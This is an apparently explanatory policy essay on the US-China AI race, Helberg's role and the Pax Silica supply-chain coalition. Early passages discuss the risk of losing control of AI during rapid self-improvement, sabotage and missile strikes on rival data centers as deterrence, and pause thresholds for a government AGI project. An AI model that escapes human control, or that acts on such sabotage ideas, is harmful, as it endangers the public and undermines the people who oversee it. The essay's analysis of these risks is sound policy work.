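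Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why haste matters even if safety research requires studying advanced models. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behavior are also of little use if the developer is under too much pressure to stop when a model fails them.

They also question whether the winner would get a decisive advantage at all. A country might need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate its rivals, and leads of that size are hard to keep. They rate AI companies' protection against theft at level two or three on a five-level scale, and stopping the most capable governments requires level five. The usual answer is that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI does most AI research, because the leader's AI would improve fastest. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold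 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of months could then be decisive. If he is right, the current American lead matters a great deal. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that people are also most likely to lose control of AI during such rapid improvement, in which case no country would have the advantage.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with strikes on data centers. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", and think governments should use the threat to keep each other from trying. Wang's involvement is a little surprising, because in January 2025 he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win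 the AI war", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might gain time but would not last, since better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government could fire them because of a mistaken report about a data center.

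### Would China hold back too?

Supporters of a race can accept most of this and still say that the United States has no choice, because China will not hold back. Whether they are right depends partly on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. The table shows the payoffs to one country under three views. Higher numbers are better, but they can be compared only within a column.

| Outcome | The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own view | Katzke and Futerman |
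|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the case for racing is right, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman's numbers instead describe a trust dilemma, where each country does better by doing what the other does. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so it wouldn't take much trust.

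Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers support their case less than they suggest. With those numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their argument therefore depends on their further claim that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and can also influence it through deterrence and agreements. That is plausible, but nobody has tested whether Beijing would respond this way.

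Helberg wants dominance rather than parity, so he would presumably rank racing alone above mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman rank it far lower because they think a lone winner would probably face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy, and much of the dispute depends on whether they are right.

They also admit that fear of China can make racing rational. In one of their examples, Washington thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if America doesn't. A government that cared only about its own survival would race. They propose an agreement that each side can verify by satellite and other means, since training a superintelligence would require enormous data centers. China's recent progress is a problem for this plan. If its companies can get close to the best American models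 with a small fraction of the computing power, inspectors who look for the largest data centers may miss important projects in smaller ones.

Michael Kuiken warned that intelligence agencies might miss a Chinese surge, which is a good reply to anyone who relies on the present lack of evidence for one. DeepSeek surprised many people in Washington even though it published its work. But the warning is at least as good a reason for better intelligence as for a crash program. Hannas, who is as worried about China as anyone on the commission, called American efforts to monitor foreign science "pathetic" and proposed a national center to do it properly. The center would cost far less than a race and would help whether or not China is racing.

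Katzke and Futerman share Kuiken's preference for an American AGI over a Chinese one, as long as America remains a democracy. But Axios had asked Kuiken about whether AGI's builders would control it, and his answer assumes they would. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said in the same interview that he worried less about light regulation than about America being "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

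Aschenbrenner gives a better reason to want a lead, which is that the leading country can use some of it to make its systems safe. This works only if the program can slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes what that would require, without taking a position on whether the government should run such a project. Managers would set danger thresholds in advance and stop work when a model crossed one. Technical staff could also call an emergency pause, and a board of experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block training of the next model. The commission proposed none of this. A government project with such rules might be safer than the current competition between companies, but it would no longer be "dedicated to racing".

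### Helberg's views on AI safety rules

Helberg's record on regulation suggests that he would not have asked for such rules. His essay for the Palantir Foundation's journal, *The Republic*, called for a single federal rule and opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a plan for preventing catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the model down. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), and predicted that regulating how companies develop models, rather than harmful uses, would make America less competitive. OpenAI added that the federal government should handle dangers to national security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

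There is a good case for federal rules, since the harm from a dangerous model would not be confined to California. But that justifies overriding state rules only if the federal government has its own. In 2024 its only binding rules aimed specifically at the most advanced models came from Biden's executive order, which Helberg's draft order would have scrapped. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, Biden's order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not have to run any particular test. It is hard to see how such light requirements could have made the United States lose its lead. It is unclear what Helberg wanted in place of Biden's order.

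His draft is easy to confuse with another that The Washington Post reported on later in 2024. ITPro Today's *Trump allies draft AI order to launch Manhattan Projects for defense* describes a plan for several "Manhattan Projects" on military technology and for "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models. Staff of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, were involved in that draft, and there is no evidence that Helberg worked on it.

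### What became of the recommendation

Congress had not funded a program to acquire AGI by November 2025, when the commission published its next annual report, and there is no sign that it has done so since. The closest it came was a provision in the December 2025 defense authorization act requiring the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

The commission's priorities had also changed. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), its new first recommendation was to bring the offices that handle export controls and sanctions into a single body. It also proposed a "quantum first" goal of having US quantum computers outperform ordinary ones in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science by 2030. Unlike the AGI recommendation, this goal had a deadline and specific tasks, so officials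 could at least tell whether they had met it.

When Trump created the Genesis Mission, a government AI program, by executive order in November 2025, he compared it to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models in one system for research in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and biotechnology. The aim is to speed up science with AI, and the order doesn't call for AGI. It also couldn't provide the multiyear funding that the commission wanted, since only Congress can do that. The Energy Department does have one real connection to the Manhattan Project, because it owns the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge that the project built.

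## What has Helberg done about AI and China in office?

The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission. Helberg works at the State Department, where his main project has been the Pax Silica coalition. He wants the United States and its partners to get the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs from one another instead of from China.

### What his office can do

Helberg's full title is Under Secretary of State for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment. He can negotiate with other governments, direct the State Department's economic staff and help decide where some foreign aid goes. He can't decide who may buy American AI chips, because the Commerce Department writes the export controls and issues the licenses. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications and can object, and the president can settle any dispute that remains.

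If Nvidia wanted to sell restricted chips to a data center in Qatar, it would need a license from the Commerce Department. Helberg could negotiate with Qatar over how to keep the chips out of Chinese hands, and his department could object to the sale, but he could not approve the sale or change the rule that requires a license.

### What members of Pax Silica promise

The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits the governments that sign it to very little. They "encourage" partnerships, "seek" solutions and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the technologies behind AI. The declaration is not binding, as Le (2026) notes in *Trump's Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project*, and it sets no deadlines, budget or procedure for disputes. On export controls, the signatories recognize only the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", so each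 country keeps its own rules.

Pax Silica's scope is much wider than its commitments. It covers energy, mineral refining, transport, factories, chips, networks, the most advanced AI models and the software built on them. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the State Department always presented it as being more about AI, though some Indian commentators took it for a semiconductor club.

The text mentions "excessive dependencies", overcapacity and dumping, which are standard American complaints about Chinese industry, but it doesn't name China. China has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for refining rare earths, metals used in motors and electronics, according to The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*. A new refinery elsewhere is a risky investment because Chinese producers can cut prices and drive it out of business.

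Helberg's remedy, which he described at the think tank CSIS, is to coordinate advance purchase agreements with the countries whose factories use the minerals. For example, manufacturers in Japan and South Korea could agree to buy an Australian refinery's output for ten years at a fixed price. The refinery could then borrow against that income even if Chinese prices fell. The mechanism is sensible, but the manufacturers might pay more than competitors who still buy from China, and the declaration does not specify who would bear that cost.

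When journalists asked in December 2025 what Pax Silica's signatories would have to do, Helberg mentioned sharing information and said his team was "still in the process of mapping different lines of efforts". *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*, a Science Business article, quotes an analyst who said the initiative looked like "a largely symbolic gesture" and that any investments would take five or more likely ten years to pay off. In January 2026 Helberg told the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that the work would consist of membership, policy and projects. Of the three, membership has advanced fastest.

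### From seven signatories to 25

Seven countries signed in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a technology think tank. The main steps in between were:

- **January 2026:** Qatar signed on the 12th, as MeriTalk reported, and the United Arab Emirates joined the same month.
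- **February:** India signed.
- **April:** The Philippines joined on the 16th, as the 13th member by The Next Web's count.
- **June:** Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama joined around the time of a summit in Washington, according to the Italian site Startmag. The European Union also signed, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms.

Press counts differ, even for the June summit. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten new countries that week. The State Department's own total in November was 25, with Taiwan as a participant that had not signed. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement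 instead and is not a formal member.

At the summit, Helberg also announced a Declaration on AI Opportunity, whose signatories prefer growth to strict regulation of AI. Thirty-five countries signed it, more than had joined Pax Silica. He added a training program with Stanford University and a "Pax Pass" to speed AI-related goods across borders, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration fits his earlier opposition to California's safety bill.

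On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration at a retreat that Helberg convened. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably follow.

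The ten governments agreed to protect infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks, as well as sensitive technologies, including manufacturing know-how that could help a hostile military. They planned five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and resilience. The agreement is more specific than the first declaration, but it creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Philippines, which is due to host the coalition's first industrial hub, was not among the ten.

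### The hub in the Philippines

In April 2026 the United States and the Philippines announced plans for a 4,000-acre industrial zone in New Clark City, north of Manila, where companies would process minerals, package chips and run computing infrastructure. The Philippines already exports many semiconductors, but it mostly does the less profitable work of assembling, testing and packaging them. Its government hopes the hub will bring better-paid stages of production, and estimates that it could attract up to $70 billion in investment and create up to 200,000 jobs. At $350,000 of investment per job, the project would rely heavily on machinery.

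The worry about jurisdiction began with the announcement. Beltran reported in *Can a US-governed ‘Pax Silica’ hub turn Philippines into a chip powerhouse?* that the zone would operate under US common law, and the State Department said it would draw on American expertise in contract law, regulation and settling disputes. This could mean an ordinary arrangement, since companies often agree that New York law will govern a contract they carry out elsewhere, and the host country still enforces its own criminal, tax and labor laws. But the United States also asked for diplomatic immunity at the site, which could have put its staff beyond the reach of Philippine courts. Joshua Bingcang, then head of the Philippine agency that owns the land, said, "That's their request but we did not agree to that."

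Helberg visited the site in May with more than a dozen American companies. He argued that investors needed certainty, because such expensive projects "need to outlive administrations in both of our countries". Philippine presidents serve a single six-year term, so he had a point, but critics of the hub fear an agreement that the next president can't easily change. In July he discussed sovereignty with the South China Morning Post and gave the Philippines a commitment on the project, according to Seth (2026), in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*. Because he made that commitment in an interview, it protects Manila much less than the written terms will.

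Bingcang's agency says that the land will stay under Philippine jurisdiction and that foreign companies will only be able to lease it. They would pay no rent for the first two years. The rent after that and the site's exact boundaries were still undecided in November, according to EconoTimes' *Manila Protesters Challenge U.S.-Led Pax Silica Plan Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

People who live nearby have more immediate worries. At full size, the hub would use up to three gigawatts of electricity and up to 90 million liters of water a day, as much water as 600,000 households use. The one supply contract that Le mentions is for 500 megawatts of solar power, a sixth of the hub's maximum electricity demand and available only in daylight. Daily Tribune's *Aeta tribe fears tech hub uprooting* (2026) reported that members of the indigenous Aeta community fear losing their homes. Bingcang said the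 project would displace no indigenous communities, but some Aeta say his agency is already pressing them to leave. Tech Policy Press, which published Le's article, has seen a letter in which the agency told a resident that the development would affect the land they occupy.

President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. defended the hub in his annual address in July but kept it off the agenda when Trump visited in November. Trump left without a deal on it (Smith, 2026, *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*). Philippine officials still hoped to sign a legal framework by the end of the year and break ground by the end of 2028.

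### How much money is there?

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Helberg said the Pax Silica Fund uses public dollars to "catalyze private sector dollars". So far the public dollars are mostly announcements. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) compared the department's announcements with public spending records:

| Amount | What it is | Status in November 2026 |
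|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Foreign aid that the State Department said in March it intended to put into the fund | No public record found of how much Congress had approved or the department had spent |
| Up to $50 million | A cargo-checking system, starting in Panama | Applications closed in August; no recipient confirmed |
| Up to $70 billion | The Philippine government's estimate of investment in the hub | No framework signed |

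Even if the State Department spent the full $250 million, that would be less than one percent of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money. To finance the Philippine hub alone, each of those dollars would have to attract about $280 from other investors. Some of them would invest without the fund if the hub looked profitable, so a large total wouldn't prove that the fund had attracted the money.

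The Panama system would combine shipping records and customs declarations, use AI to flag suspicious cargo and let trusted shippers through faster. The US State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) for applicants calls for proposals that also cover later expansion to other Pax Silica countries. The public listing gives the program's estimated funding as zero dollars, which may just be a clerical error. It is also unclear how a wrongly flagged company could get the mistake corrected. A Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, but it might not identify who receives the money.

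Pax Silica will benefit American technology companies, as its critics say, and Helberg would probably agree, since it is meant to attract their investment. It is harder to show that Palantir in particular will benefit. Palantir sells help with combining scattered records, so it could be a natural bidder for a system like the one in Panama, but there is no public evidence that it applied. Helberg has certified that he sold his Palantir shares. A published list of bidders and recusals would address suspicions about Palantir better than his general assurances.

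### Choosing between Washington and Beijing

In August 2026 the State Department prepared a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI declaration in June. According to ChinaTechNews (2026), the signatories would have to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's competing framework. That framework is most likely the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The demand went well beyond the June declaration, in which the countries had agreed on an approach to regulation that did not require them to stop working with China.

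It is unclear how they answered. The Asia Society describes Southeast Asian countries as hedging, which makes sense for governments that trade heavily with both sides. Kazakhstan, which had just joined Pax Silica, shares a long border with China. In the Philippines, the demand strengthened an existing complaint. Cathleen De Guzman, who leads a network of groups opposed to the hub, told Le that the country "is being dragged into the wars" between the United States and China.

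China's official line on the San Francisco Declaration is hostile. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of forming an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain. The charge of exclusion is fair, since the purpose is to keep China out, but the declaration itself doesn't blockade anything. Washington also remained open to talks with China. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen within days of the signing, with AI and technology trade among the subjects.

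### The American lead and Anthropic's models

Helberg told Seth in July 2026 that he expected the United States to stay ahead because it could use its "incredible companies", while China relied on the state to direct AI (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). This contrast is too simple, because the best Chinese models also come from companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the American government had just intervened heavily in an American one.

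In early June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, on unspecified national security grounds. It restored access three weeks later. Helberg said the government had wanted to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries, and had worked out how to release the models safely. Preventing such attacks is a reasonable aim when models are good at finding flaws in software. His explanation shows that he accepts government control over the release of a dangerous model, at least by the federal government.

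But the order applied to allies as well as adversaries. A bank in Tokyo that used Fable 5 to check its software would have lost the model overnight, although Japan was a founding member of Pax Silica. Helberg has called digital sovereignty, the idea that countries should control their own technology, "backward and counterproductive". He prefers "innovation sovereignty" and warns that the alternative leads to "synchronized mediocrity". The three weeks in June gave most countries a good reason to keep a second supplier, even if he is right that they can't afford to build a leading model themselves. Some of the cheapest options are Chinese models that anyone can download.

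### Has he changed his mind?

Pax Silica is close to the "techno-bloc" that Helberg proposed in his 2021 book. His position on chip exports is less clear. In December 2025, the same week that Pax Silica held its first summit, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Helberg's belief that "parity means the West is losing" suggests he might have objected, but he does not appear to have publicly defended or opposed the decision. When an Australian journalist asked him that month whether Pax Silica would mean curbing exports to China, he gave no direct answer. Officials rarely contradict their president, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thinks.

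Sales to the Gulf fit his policy better. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are members and can offer energy and large state investment funds. The declaration's promise of access to AI technology would mean little to them without chips. Helberg doesn't seem to have said how many chips they should get or what safeguards he would require.

He has also been optimistic about jobs. In *Jacob Helberg on Pax Silica & the New Global Order*, a podcast by Palantir co-founder Lonsdale, he argued that personal computers displaced 3.5 million jobs but that the software industry created 19 million more. The comparison may hold for today's AI tools, but it doesn't work for AGI, which by definition could also do the cognitive work in the new jobs.

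Helberg still talks about building the "SI (super intelligence) ecosystem of tomorrow". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the phrase doesn't necessarily refer to the AGI recommendation. Pax Silica has no AGI program, and private companies decide what models to build. Congress never funded the crash program, so in practice Pax Silica has taken its place in Helberg's work.

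The two could still work together. A DX rating has little force in Taiwan, or in the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Agreements with those governments could help fill that gap. For now, a Pax Silica member can refuse a request for chips or machines without breaking any promise.
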